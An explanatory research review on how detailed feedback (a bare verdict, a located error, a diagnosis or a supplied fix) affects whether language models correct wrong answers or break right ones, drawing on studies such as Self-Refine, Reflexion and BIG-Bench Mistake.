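# Telling a language model where its output is wrong versus telling it only that it is wrong

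## Kinds of feedback and how revision is measured

A large language model can revise its output when feedback from a user, a program or another model is added to its prompt. People use this loop for mathematics, code, translation and summaries. The feedback can range from a statement that the answer is wrong to the specific step, line or phrase at fault. More specific feedback usually takes more work to produce, and the critic may identify the wrong place. Its value therefore depends on how often the new version is right, how much sound material the model changes, and how often it tries to fix errors that don't exist.

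### Generate, judge, locate, diagnose, rewrite

Correcting a model's wrong output involves four tasks: judging that it is wrong, locating the error, diagnosing it (working out what the error is and why it is one) and rewriting the text. In *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, Pan, Saxon and colleagues compare the model that wrote the text to a patient, which a critic diagnoses and a refining model treats. The critic is whatever supplies the feedback, and the reviser is the model that rewrites the text. One model can do both.

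Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, use a coarser division into initial response, feedback and refinement. They note that some systems skip the feedback stage and have the model rewrite directly, so nobody can see whether it found the error or just tried again.

Detecting errors and fixing them are worth measuring separately, because a model can be good at one and bad at the other. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested three older models on their own wrong solutions to grade-school word problems. GPT-3.5 recognized 137 of its 168 wrong solutions as wrong but fixed only 45 when Li asked it to check its work. Claude 3 Haiku recognized 15 of 148, yet fixed 43. The detection figures need some caution because Li showed the models only wrong solutions, so a model that called everything wrong would have scored 100 percent.

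### The ladder of feedback

Take a small problem. Someone has three boxes of 12 pens, gives 4 pens away and shares the rest equally among 8 people. How many pens does each person get? The model writes:

1. 3 × 12 = 36
2. 36 − 4 = 34
3. 34 ÷ 8 = 4.25

The answer should be 4, and the only mistake is in step 2. Step 3 divides correctly but uses a wrong number, so a critic who first notices the odd quarter of a pen might well blame the division.

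| Kind of feedback | What the model receives | Jobs done for it | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "The answer is wrong." | Judge | Locate, diagnose, rewrite |
| Holistic critique | "The plan is sensible, but the work is careless. Check it again." | Judge, and a vague part of the diagnosis | Locate, finish the diagnosis, rewrite |
| Bare pointer | "Step 2 is wrong." | Judge, locate | Diagnose, rewrite |
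| Pointer with diagnosis | "Step 2 is wrong: it takes away 2 pens instead of 4." | Judge, locate, diagnose | Rewrite |
| Supplied fix | "Step 2 should read 36 − 4 = 32." | All of them, for this step | Copy the line and redo step 3 |

A holistic critique is prose about the output as a whole, while a localized pointer marks one place in it, with or without a reason. In a translation, that place is a span of words, and the feedback model in *LLMRefine* (2023) lists the location, type and severity of each error. For meeting summaries, the feedback in *What's Wrong?* (2024) starts with the type of error and a short note on why and where it occurs, and can also include a full explanation and a suggested rewrite.

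The kinds of feedback can be compared by how many bits of information they carry. A verdict has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit, and only when right and wrong were equally likely beforehand. For a model that is right nine times in ten, a true verdict carries about 0.47 bits on average. Once the reviser knows that a solution of n steps has gone wrong, naming the first wrong step adds up to log₂ n bits, which is about 1.6 bits for the three steps in the pen example and 5 for a solution of 32 steps. Prose can carry far more. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) gives a maximum of 3.3 bits for a score from 1 to 10 and about 17,600 for a text of 1,024 tokens. Most critiques leave nearly all of that capacity unused. For example, "Check your arithmetic carefully" is longer than "step 2" but narrows the search less.

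*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how much different kinds of feedback help a learner over repeated attempts. The learner has to find a hidden chain of L correct steps and picks each step from K candidates. The paper's measure of difficulty roughly tracks how many attempts can still teach the learner something new. Ignoring constant factors, it grows as K^L when the feedback is only whether the whole chain is right, as K × L when the feedback is the index of the first wrong step, and as L when that step is also corrected. It stays constant when the feedback is the full solution. For three steps and ten candidates per step, these come to 1,000, 30, 3 and 1. The index helps so much because the learner can work out the chain one step at a time. The gap should be much smaller in practice, because a language model does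 not choose blindly and would probably rank a correct step such as 36 − 4 = 32 near the top without any help.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested feedback at several levels of detail on actual revisions. They took answers that OpenAI's o3 had written to hard user queries and had another model plant an error in each, such as a swapped name, a reversed condition or a missing detail. Two revisers then tried to improve the answers, and a judge model checked whether the planted error was gone.

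| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Verdict | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Each kind of feedback in the table works better than the one above it, and the smaller model gains more throughout. The two middle rows are based on 400 outputs and the outer rows on 2,000, so Gemini's gains of about three points from one row to the next are rough estimates. The table also has no row for feedback that only points to where the error is, since stating what the problem is comes closer to a diagnosis.

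### Why comparisons mislead

A model told that "step 2 is wrong" also learns that its answer is probably wrong. Comparing this kind of pointer with no feedback therefore doesn't separate the effect of the location from the effect of the verdict. A fairer control is to tell the model only that its answer is wrong. For Gemini, that verdict accounts for 3.4 of the 6.5 points between no feedback and a statement of the problem.

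A critique can also reveal where an error is without naming the step. The general-sounding remark "You slipped in the subtraction" identifies step 2 of the pen solution as surely as its number would, because that solution contains only one subtraction. *Feedback Friction* (2025) includes a condition in which the model reflects on its own answer. The model is instructed to say which step is wrong and how to reach the right answer, so the result is closer to a pointer with a diagnosis than to a holistic critique.

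When feedback includes the correction, the model no longer has to find it. A model that receives 36 − 4 = 32 only has to copy that line and redo a division. If it then gets 4, it has followed an instruction, but the result doesn't show whether it could have found the correction itself. Much of Qwen3-8B's improvement from 65.9 to 80.8 percent probably comes from applying corrections it was given.

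Complete systems combine still more kinds of feedback. Zou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction*, break a solution into claims, check them in order with the help of algebra software and stop at the first one that fails. The reviser receives the location of the error, the reason the claim fails and the evidence. Across four current models, this method beat Self-Refine, in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own answer, by 13.5 percentage points on competition mathematics. It also used about 89,000 tokens per problem, compared with 36,000 for Self-Refine, on the one model for which Zou and colleagues give that comparison. Because the 13.5-point gain is for the whole system, we can't tell how much of it came from giving the location.

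### Correction, breakage and the break-even point

Accuracy before and after revision is the usual measure, and it hides two opposite flows. Let A be the share of outputs that are right before revision. The correction rate c is the share of wrong outputs that are right afterwards, and the breakage rate b is the share of right outputs that are wrong afterwards. A share A starts right, and 1 − b of those outputs stay right. A share 1 − A starts wrong, and c of those become right. Accuracy after revision is therefore

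A′ = A(1 − b) + (1 − A)c.

These quantities often go by other names. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls 1 − b the confidence level and c the critique score, and *S²R* (2025) calls the two rates "incorrect to correct" and "correct to incorrect".

Subtracting A from both sides gives the change in accuracy:

A′ − A = (1 − A)c − Ab.

Revision raises accuracy when (1 − A)c > Ab, or equivalently when the starting accuracy A is below c/(b + c). Above that threshold, revision lowers accuracy.

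Whether revision improves a model's accuracy depends partly on how accurate the model was at the start. In tests on grade-school mathematics, Yang and colleagues asked two older models the same questions again. Llama 3 8B broke 8.3 percent of its right answers and corrected 44.9 percent of its wrong ones, which raised its accuracy from 71.0 to 78.1 percent. GPT-4 Turbo broke only 3.2 percent and corrected 23.9 percent, but its accuracy fell from 93.6 to 92.1 percent because it started above its break-even point, the starting accuracy at which broken and corrected answers cancel out. That point is about 88 percent for GPT-4 Turbo and 84 percent for Llama.

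The condition tightens quickly as models improve. According to *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026), the correction rate must exceed three times the breakage rate at a starting accuracy of 75 percent, and nineteen times at 95 percent. A model that starts at 95 percent and breaks more than one in nineteen of its right answers will lose accuracy even if it corrects every wrong one. Starting accuracy can have the same effect within a single benchmark. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a materials science test, five models that revised their own answers made 342 worse and 233 better. The loss was 2.6 percent on easy questions and 1.1 percent on hard ones, where the models had fewer right answers to break.

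Revision appears to work better on more recent models. Zou and colleagues started from 680 solutions, of which 287 were right. Their system corrected 152 of the 393 wrong ones and broke 5 of the right ones, so c is 38.7 percent, b is 1.7 percent, and accuracy rises from 42.2 to 63.8 percent. Self-Refine, starting from the same solutions, corrected 17.3 percent of the wrong ones and broke 4.5 percent of the right ones, which raised accuracy to 50.3 percent. The break-even points are roughly 96 percent for Zou and colleagues' system and 79 percent for Self-Refine, but these figures are not a reliable guide to easier problems. On the 30 problems that all four models had initially solved, Zou and colleagues' system lost a little accuracy and Self-Refine lost none.

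Both rates depend on the whole set-up, including the task and everything in the prompt. In one of Reitich's experiments, a model revised 357 programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them, but it broke 100 when the prompt also included material that another model had supplied to help.

With repeated revision, accuracy converges on the break-even point, c/(b + c), if b and c stay the same from round to round and the model sees only its latest answer. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives this result for single questions. Accuracy therefore rises if it starts below that value and falls if it starts above it.

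Counting how many wrong outputs a revision corrects and how many right ones it breaks assumes that each output is either right or wrong. Translations and summaries get quality scores instead, which makes corrections and breakage harder to separate. Some experiments also measure only one of the two. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted an error in every output, so their percentages measure correction but not breakage.

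### Where the feedback comes from

Feedback can differ in its source as well as its detail. Oracle feedback comes from the known correct answer or from human labels, so it is true by construction. Tool feedback comes from a program such as a compiler or a test suite, and is reliable about whatever the program checks. Self-generated feedback comes from the model that wrote the output.

Unlike feedback from an oracle, everyday human feedback doesn't always concern an error. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. In the real conversations they collected, a model classified only 47.9 percent of the feedback as applying to everyone who might ask the same question.

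Feedback can combine sources. In the self-reflection condition of *Feedback Friction*, the model writes its own critique with access to the correct answer, which comes from an oracle.

An oracle can also change the breakage rate without making the reviser any better at revising. Reitich goes back to the GPT-4 results in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), where the model began with 191 of 200 problems right. When the model decided for itself what to revise, it ended with 183. When an oracle verdict restricted revision to wrong answers, it ended with 195. The oracle procedure left right answers alone, so b was zero and the gain came from correcting four of the nine wrong answers. The totals for the unaided run fit anything from no corrections and 8 breakages to 9 corrections and 17 breakages. A large part of the 12-answer difference therefore comes from protecting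 answers that were already right.

Kamoi and colleagues call oracle set-ups unrealistic because a system in real use has no answer key. They conclude that such set-ups cannot settle whether models correct themselves, and they see producing feedback as the bottleneck. That seems right for self-correction. But an oracle is the best way to test the narrower question of whether a correct pointer to an error helps a reviser more than a verdict or a holistic critique does, because it ensures that the pointer is correct.

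True pointers may well be hard to obtain without an answer key. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) reports that models struggled to find mistakes but could correct them once they had the location. Another question is how false pointers affect wrong outputs and outputs that were already right.

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, hints about the error's location reduced GPT-3.5's corrections from 45 to 26 and Claude 3 Haiku's from 43 to 19. DeepSeek's model went from 5 corrections to 8 out of 30, although Li reports in the abstract that the hints hurt all the models. The models generated the hints by trying to find the error themselves, and Li did not check them against human labels. The results therefore apply only to self-generated hints, and accurate ones might have had the opposite effect.

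## Feedback that says only that the answer is wrong

Correctly telling a model that its answer is wrong usually raises accuracy, even though the model isn't told what to change. The model gets another attempt, can rule out its previous answer, and has a reason to check its work for the error. The first two help even without a critique, so a fair test of a critique measures how much it adds to them.

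### What a second attempt is worth

Suppose a model answers 60 percent of problems correctly. An oracle tells it which answers are wrong, it tries those problems again from scratch, and this time it solves 30 percent of them. Its accuracy is now

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72.

The model retried without seeing its first answers or any critique. If it had retried every problem and kept the new answers, it would have scored 0.6 again on average. The 12-point gain therefore comes entirely from knowing which first answers to keep.

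A model succeeds less often on retries than on first attempts because the problems it failed are harder than average. If a model solves half of the problems 95 percent of the time and the other half 25 percent of the time, its first attempts succeed 60 percent of the time overall. But nearly all of its failures come from the hard half, and a fresh attempt at the failed problems succeeds only 29 percent of the time.

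A verdict of right or wrong is even more useful on multiple-choice questions. If a yes-or-no answer is correctly marked wrong, the other answer must be right. With five options, four remain, so a random guess has a one in four chance of being right. Allowing another guess if that one is also correctly marked wrong raises the overall chance of finding the answer to one half.

### Gains that came from the answer key

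Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023), in *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, introduced a loop called RCI, for "recursively criticizes and improves". The model answers, is prompted to look for problems in its answer, and then rewrites the answer. On reasoning benchmarks, they ran the loop at most twice with GPT-3.5 and stopped it as soon as the answer matched the answer key. An appendix gives the results of running the loop without the key.

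| Benchmark | First answer | RCI, key stops the loop | RCI, no key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 78.0% | 85.4% | 72.8% |
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 94.5% | 97.6% | 86.6% |
| AQuA (algebra, multiple choice) | 60.2% | 67.3% | 59.8% |
| CommonSenseQA (five options) | 64.6% | 68.1% | 46.1% |
| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 48.8% | 61.8% | 48.8% |

Both runs used the same prompts. The 12.6-point gap between them on GSM8K consists of answers that were right at some stage before the unaided loop changed them to wrong ones. Kim and colleagues noticed the problem themselves and attributed it to critiques that found fault with correct answers.

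On StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions, the model was asked to revise only when the answer key showed it was wrong, so switching its answer every time it was asked would have scored 100 percent. It corrected only about a quarter of its wrong answers. One likely reason is that the prompt asked it to look for problems without saying outright that the answer was wrong, though *Feedback Friction* also found that models failed to use feedback that was correct and much more detailed.

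A critique can also hurt an agent that was already doing well. *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web* (2023) tested RCI on simple web tasks with and without a round of explicit self-criticism. When the task was to click a requested button, the agent always succeeded without the round, but only 84 to 92 percent of the time with it, depending on another setting. On a checkbox task, the same round raised the success rate from between 87 and 94 percent to between 94 and 100 percent.

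In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues tested methods like this one on four models without using the answer key. GPT-4 fell from 191 to 183 right answers out of 200, which was one of the milder results. After one round, GPT-3.5's accuracy dropped from 75.8 to 38.1 percent on CommonSenseQA, and Llama 2's dropped from 62.0 to 43.5 percent on GSM8K, then to 36.5 percent after a second round.

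The wording of the request affected accuracy, but none of the wordings tested raised it. GPT-4 Turbo lost 3.5 points on GSM8K in the first round when prompted to report any serious problems, but only half a point when prompted to verify the answer and explain. A request to find problems suggests that there are some, much as a user's challenge does, and such challenges also lead models to abandon right answers.

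With the answer key restored, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8 to 89.7 percent on CommonSenseQA, and GPT-4 rose from 82.0 to 85.5 percent. Neither gain is good evidence that the critiques helped, because the models had up to two more attempts at each question they got wrong. Guessing at random among the remaining options would have brought GPT-3.5 to 87.9 percent and GPT-4 to 91 percent.

In one of the successful corrections that Huang and colleagues print, GPT-3.5 reached the right answer after misidentifying its mistake. Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of guests don't turn up. She invites 16 friends, and each bag costs $2. GPT-3.5 removed the absent guests and then multiplied by 0.75, which allowed for them twice and gave $18. When it was prompted to find problems with this answer, its response gave the figure of 0.75 bags per invited guest as the mistake, although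 that figure comes from the question. It then multiplied 16 by 3/4 and got the correct answer, $24. Any count of corrected answers would include this one, despite the false diagnosis.

Critiques use extra computation, which is another reason to compare them with plain retries. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model criticize one another's answers. Huang and colleagues compared debate on GSM8K with a majority vote among the same number of independent answers. The vote scored higher, with 85.3 percent against 83.2 for six answers per question and 88.2 percent against 83.0 for nine.

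### When a reflection beats a retry

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) offers better evidence that a written explanation can add something to a verdict of right or wrong. Its agent attempts a task, receives a signal of success or failure, writes a short note on what went wrong and what to do differently, and keeps the note in its prompt for the next attempt.

Reflexion tested written reflection on 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. After each attempt, a program compared the answer with the answer key, so the verdicts were oracle feedback. With reflection, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 68 to 80 percent when it was given the relevant passages. Plain retries solved none of the questions the model had gotten wrong the first time, so extra attempts alone can't explain the gain. Including the agent's last attempt in the prompt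 helped somewhat, and adding the written reflection raised accuracy by another 8 points.

A smaller experiment on code tested the system's components separately. GPT-4 worked on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust and checked its answers with tests it had written itself.

| Set-up | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 60% |
| Reflection without tests | 52% |
| Tests without reflection | 60% |
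| Tests and reflection | 68% |

Without tests, the agent had no way to determine when a program was finished, and it damaged programs that already worked. With tests but no reflection, it was told that a program had failed but still did no better than a single attempt. This evidence suggests that a pass/fail result and an explanation of the failure are each of little use without the other, but each 8-point difference here represents only four problems.

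Whether the notes help also depends on the model and the task. A weaker open model, StarChat-beta, solved 26 percent of a set of Python problems with or without *Reflexion*. Shinn and colleagues stopped a test on a simulated shopping site after four trials because the agent's notes weren't helping.

### Self-Refine and its three kinds of feedback

Most of these tests use questions with one right answer, but *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) mainly uses tasks without one. The model criticizes and rewrites its own output for up to four rounds, with the earlier drafts and feedback in its prompt.

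With GPT-4, revision raised the share of programs that the model sped up from 27.3 to 36.0 percent. A GPT-4 judge preferred the revised dialogue responses to the originals 74.6 percent of the time. In blind comparisons, the researchers preferred the revised version by 75 to 21 percent when the task was to reverse the sentiment of a review. Extra attempts don't seem to account for these gains, because human judges also preferred one refined output to all four drafts in a set of independent attempts.

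Grade-school math was the exception, with GPT-4 improving only from 92.9 to 93.1 percent and ChatGPT from 74.8 to 75.0. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94 percent of the solutions, although about a quarter of all the solutions were wrong. When an oracle sent only wrong answers for revision, ChatGPT reached 76.2 percent, correcting about 6 percent of its errors.

In the oracle test by Huang and colleagues, a very similar model corrected about 35 percent of its errors on the same benchmark. The prompts probably explain much of the difference. A model that finds no problem leaves its answer unchanged, so a prompt that pushes it to find problems leads it to change more answers, both right and wrong.

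Madaan and colleagues tested how much the feedback mattered by replacing it with generic feedback, such as "Improve the efficiency of the code", and then by removing it while still letting the model rewrite its output.

| Task and model | None | Generic | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acronyms (GPT-3.5) | 48.0 | 54.0 | 56.4 |
| Faster code (ChatGPT) | 24.8 | 26.0 | 27.5 |
| Sentiment reversal (ChatGPT) | 0 | 31.2 | 43.2 |

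For code, the first drafts scored 23.9. Rewriting without feedback raised the score to 24.8, generic feedback to 26.0, and specific feedback to 27.5. The 1.5-point difference between generic and specific feedback amounts to 15 programs in a set of 1,000, which chance could easily produce. For acronyms, generic feedback produced most of the improvement, and specific feedback added 2.4 points, or about six acronyms out of 250. Only sentiment reversal shows a clear advantage for specific feedback, at 12 points, and the model failed completely at that task without feedback.

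These figures can't show whether the location of a problem helps, because the specific feedback contained much more than a location. The prompt called for feedback that was "specific", meaning that it picked out concrete phrases to change, and "actionable", meaning that it proposed a concrete improvement. In one example, a program adds the numbers from 1 to N in a loop. The feedback identifies the loop as slow and supplies the formula n(n+1)/2 to use instead. The equivalent in the pen problem would be giving the model the fix, not just telling it that the error is in step 2.

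Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 failures in code and math. The feedback put the error in the wrong place in 33 percent of them and suggested an unsuitable fix in 61 percent. The reviser mishandled good feedback in only 6 percent. Unsuitable fixes were thus a more common cause of failure than wrong locations, at least when one model wrote both. In a third of 35 successes, the feedback was partly wrong, so a reviser can sometimes succeed despite flawed feedback.

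On one task, part of the improvement from self-feedback came from telling the model a requirement that the first prompt had left unclear. The model had to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts, and Madaan and colleagues reported that self-feedback raised ChatGPT's coverage of them from 44 to 67 percent. Huang and colleagues pointed out that the first prompt had never clearly asked for all the concepts, while the feedback step listed the missing ones. When they stated the requirement in the first prompt, a single attempt covered 81.8 percent, and adding the Self-Refine loop lowered coverage to 75.1 percent.

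Another way to make feedback less vague is to split it by type of error. Nathani, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *MAF*, argue that a single prompt covering every kind of mistake yields vague feedback, which gets worse for the types listed late in the prompt. Their system uses separate critics for missing steps, redundancy, factual errors and so on, with a code interpreter for syntax. On math problems padded with irrelevant facts, it improved on the base models by up to 20 percent in relative terms. But its critics also quote the faulty step, and some are programs, so the gain isn't evidence for general critiques. Nathani and colleagues also had to tune the number of refinement rounds, because too many made solutions worse.

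### Revising without a critique

A simple control for a critique is to ask the same model to improve its answer without one. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarize one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story, and then either rewrite the summary directly or write a critique first and use it to revise the summary. One critique was that the summary should have mentioned that the story took place in a video game.

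Revisions based on critiques beat direct revisions only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. That comparison favors critiques, since the model did not select from several direct revisions. When it wrote eight direct revisions and kept the one it rated best, direct revision looked at least as good and possibly better. The results are noisy, but Saunders and colleagues conclude that critiques may not be worth using when both methods get the same amount of computation.

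Model size made a clearer difference. The larger models improved their summaries with or without a critique, while the smaller ones gained little or nothing. In the main comparison, a model could keep its original summary if it rated the new one lower. Without that option, small models did especially badly when they revised from a critique.

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) made the same comparison for harmful answers. They showed a model one of its own answers, such as advice on breaking into a neighbor's wifi, and a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The model critiqued the answer under that principle and then rewrote the answer. The researchers repeated this up to four times per prompt and trained a new model on the revised answers.

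Bai and colleagues also had models revise their responses without writing a critique first, and scored the results with another model trained on human judgments of harmlessness. Small models' revisions scored better when they followed a critique, but for large models there was no noticeable difference. Many of the critiques they read from their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, were inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the original responses. They kept the critique step because it might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

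I suspect the critique added so little because the instruction to remove any harmful, unethical or illegal content already specified what to fix. A model that can recognize such content doesn't need a critique to point it out. But telling a model to remove the errors from a math solution doesn't help if it can't find them. Huang and colleagues likewise accept that self-correction can improve the style or safety of a response, and they argue that whether it works on a task depends on whether the model can judge its own output there.

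### Newer models and checkable answers

If that explanation is right, unaided revision should also work in reasoning tasks where answers are easy to check. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five newer models without tools, answer keys or outside feedback. The easiest task to check was SAT, in which the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Finding them is hard, but checking them only requires going through the formula clause by clause. The other tasks included BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning puzzles, and Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge.

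The correction and breakage rates below are calculated from the reported counts of answers that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. The BBEH and exam figures cover only multiple-choice questions.

| Model and task | Before | After | Correction rate | Breakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH | 35.0% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
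| Claude Haiku 4.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0% | 13.5% | 12% | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, SAT | 97.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH | 84.0% | 85.1% | 25% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 34.2% | 35.4% | 16% | 27% |

On SAT, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected three quarters of its wrong answers and kept all its right ones. On the exam, it changed most of its right answers to wrong ones, but its score still rose slightly because it had so few right answers to begin with. Many of those were probably guesses, which the model replaced with other guesses. For both models, the changes in score on BBEH and the exam were too small to be statistically significant.

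These results qualify the older finding that self-correction lowers accuracy in reasoning. Pooled over the five models, revision improved scores on all of Stav and colleagues' benchmarks. They also had two AI judges rate how easy the answers in each BBEH subtask were to check, and the subtasks rated easier to check gained more from revision, with a rank correlation of 0.65.

But the design allows other explanations. On SAT the models revised directly, while on BBEH and the exam they wrote a critique first, so the critique may have caused some of the extra breakage. The study also compares two or three model calls with a single one. A model that can check a SAT solution could also produce several and keep one that passes, which would be the plain retry baseline.

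When a task has no clear standard of correctness, a model may change its answer without a good reason. In Codenames, a game where one player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99 percent of turns when it could revise, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved, so the drop seems specific to this model on this task.

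Reasoning models complicate the question because they often check and revise their work before they answer. Stav and colleagues suggest this as one reason the Gemini Pro models gained so little outside SAT. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), whose tests include reasoning models, points out that asking such a model to revise measures the value of one more round on top of the checking it has already done. The study looks for signals that could show, before a revision, whether to ask for one, which would protect some right answers without an oracle.

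Even a model that has noticed something wrong may not recover. *AhaPro* (2026), a study of reasoning on picture puzzles, distinguishes between failing to find a better hypothesis and finding one but not adopting it. Correctly telling a model that its answer is wrong gives it a reason to drop that answer, so the feedback may well help it adopt a better one. The feedback is much less helpful for finding a better answer, since in a problem with thousands of possible answers it rules out only one.

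## Pointing to the first wrong step in a chain of reasoning

A critic who names the first wrong step also implies that the steps before it are right. In the pen problem, if step 2 is the first mistake, the model can keep 3 × 12 = 36 and only has to redo the rest. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues measured how much this helps, and their answer became a common premise of later work on self-correction.

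### Labeling the first mistake

The experiment needed solutions whose first mistake was already known. Tyen and colleagues had PaLM 2 Unicorn, a Google model, solve problems one step at a time and published 2,186 of its solutions as the BIG-Bench Mistake dataset. The problems came from five tasks: sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects that people swap, deducing an order from clues, multistep arithmetic, and closing a string of brackets in the right order. For the first four tasks, at least three people read each solution from the top and stopped at the first wrong step, and they agreed almost perfectly. A program did most of the labeling for the bracket problems.

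In one of the word-sorting solutions, the words to be sorted are *hypochlorite*, *ponderosa*, *phone* and *credulity*. Step 4 mistakenly leaves *hypochlorite* out of the combined list, but step 5 gives all four words in the right order. A solution can therefore contain a mistake and still end in the right answer, and this is common in some tasks. In logical deduction, at least 39 of the 45 solutions with right answers contained a mistake.

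Tyen and colleagues first asked five models to find the mistakes. An answer counted as correct only if it named the exact step or correctly reported that there was no mistake. GPT-4 did best, scoring 52.87 percent when it gave a yes-or-no judgment on each step. PaLM 2 Unicorn scored between 17 and 25 percent, depending on the prompt. Asking for more reasoning had uneven effects. When GPT-4 reasoned about each step before judging it, it scored 90.67 percent on the swapping task but 10.33 percent on logical deduction. More checking also produced more false alarms. On solutions to the bracket task that contained no mistake, GPT-4 was right 98 percent of the time when it was asked one question about the whole solution, but 14 percent of the time when it reasoned about each step.

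### Backtracking

The second experiment gave the true location to a procedure called backtracking:

1. PaLM 2 Unicorn solves the problem at temperature 0, which means that it always picks the likeliest next token.
2. The label supplies the number of the first wrong step. If the label reports no mistake, the solution stays as it is.
3. A program deletes the wrong step and everything after it. The model writes that step again, continuing from the steps that remain, at temperature 1, which adds randomness.
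4. The new step often turns out identical to the old one, so the model gets up to eight tries to produce a different one.
5. The model continues from the new step to a final answer, again at temperature 0.

As a control, Tyen and colleagues ran the same procedure from a randomly chosen location.

| Task | Average steps | Corrected, true location | Corrected, random location | Broken, true location | Broken, random location |
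|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 11.7 | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Swapped objects | 5.4 | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 5.0 | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Closing brackets | 24.5 | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

When given the true location of the first wrong step, the model corrected 1.7 to 3.5 times as many wrong answers as when given a random location. On the swapped-object problems, accuracy on the wrong solutions rose by 43.92 points with the true location and by 20.39 with a random one. The advantage was largest on the bracket problems, which had the longest solutions, so a random choice was least likely to land on the step with the mistake.

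A random location is an odd control, though. Backtracking to any step before the mistake also deletes the mistake, so it can lead to a correction even though the location is wrong. The random draw could also be "no mistake", in which case nothing changed. Most importantly, Tyen and colleagues didn't compare backtracking with solving the incorrectly answered problems again from scratch. Their results show that a true location beats a random one, but not how much it improves on a correct verdict followed by a plain retry.

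Solutions without a marked mistake stayed as they were, so every answer that went from right to wrong when the model was given the true location had originally been right despite a mistake, like the word-sorting example. The location was accurate each time, but the model had already recovered from that mistake, and its new attempt didn't always recover. Checking the final answer before acting on the location would prevent this, but that requires a reliable way to tell whether the answer is right.

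Tyen and colleagues chose 255 wrong solutions and 45 right ones for each of the four tasks that people labeled, because they wanted as many mistakes as possible for the annotators' time. Accuracy on that sample means little, but the correction and breakage rates can be applied to any starting accuracy. For swapped objects, c is 0.4392 and b is 0.0667. A model that starts at 50 percent would reach

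0.5 × 0.9333 + 0.5 × 0.4392 = 0.686.

A model that starts at 99 percent accuracy would drop to 92.8 percent. The break-even starting accuracy is 0.4392/(0.4392 + 0.0667), or about 87 percent. For word sorting it is 68 percent, so even the true error locations would lower the accuracy of a model that already sorts 80 percent of its lists correctly.

Only three of the 45 solutions for swapped objects broke, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the breakage rate is wide, from about 1 to 18 percent. This puts the break-even point anywhere between 71 and 97 percent. The advantage of giving the true location when correcting wrong answers is much more certain, because it appears in all five tasks, each with at least 255 wrong solutions.

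### How accurate a pointer has to be

In practice, some pointers will be false. Tyen and colleagues simulated this by giving the true location a set share of the time and a false one otherwise. In most tasks, the gain on originally wrong answers exceeded the loss on originally right ones once about 60 to 70 percent of the pointers were accurate.

That threshold marks where c exceeds b, which is enough for a model that starts at 50 percent accuracy. But a model that starts at 90 percent needs c to be more than nine times b. Even with true error locations, only arithmetic among the five tasks met that condition.

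Tyen and colleagues then tried to build a critic that could reach the threshold. They trained PaLM 2 Otter, a much smaller model than Unicorn, to judge single steps, training it on four tasks and testing it on the fifth. It beat Unicorn prompted with a few worked examples in four of the five tasks, including swapped objects, where it scored 37.67 percent against Unicorn's 18 percent. But its best score was still far short of the 60 percent threshold, and it scored only 6 percent in logical deduction. The experiment suggests that some skill at finding mistakes carries over between tasks, but it didn't produce a critic good enough to use.

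### Can models correct what they cannot find?

The title's argument can be put in three steps:

1. Models are bad at finding the first mistake in a solution.
2. Models can correct a mistake once they have its location.
3. Finding mistakes is therefore the main obstacle to self-correction.

In 2023, Tyen and colleagues found good evidence for pointing out the first wrong step, at least with the models and prompts they tried. Those models are now old, and only new tests can show whether the result holds for current ones.

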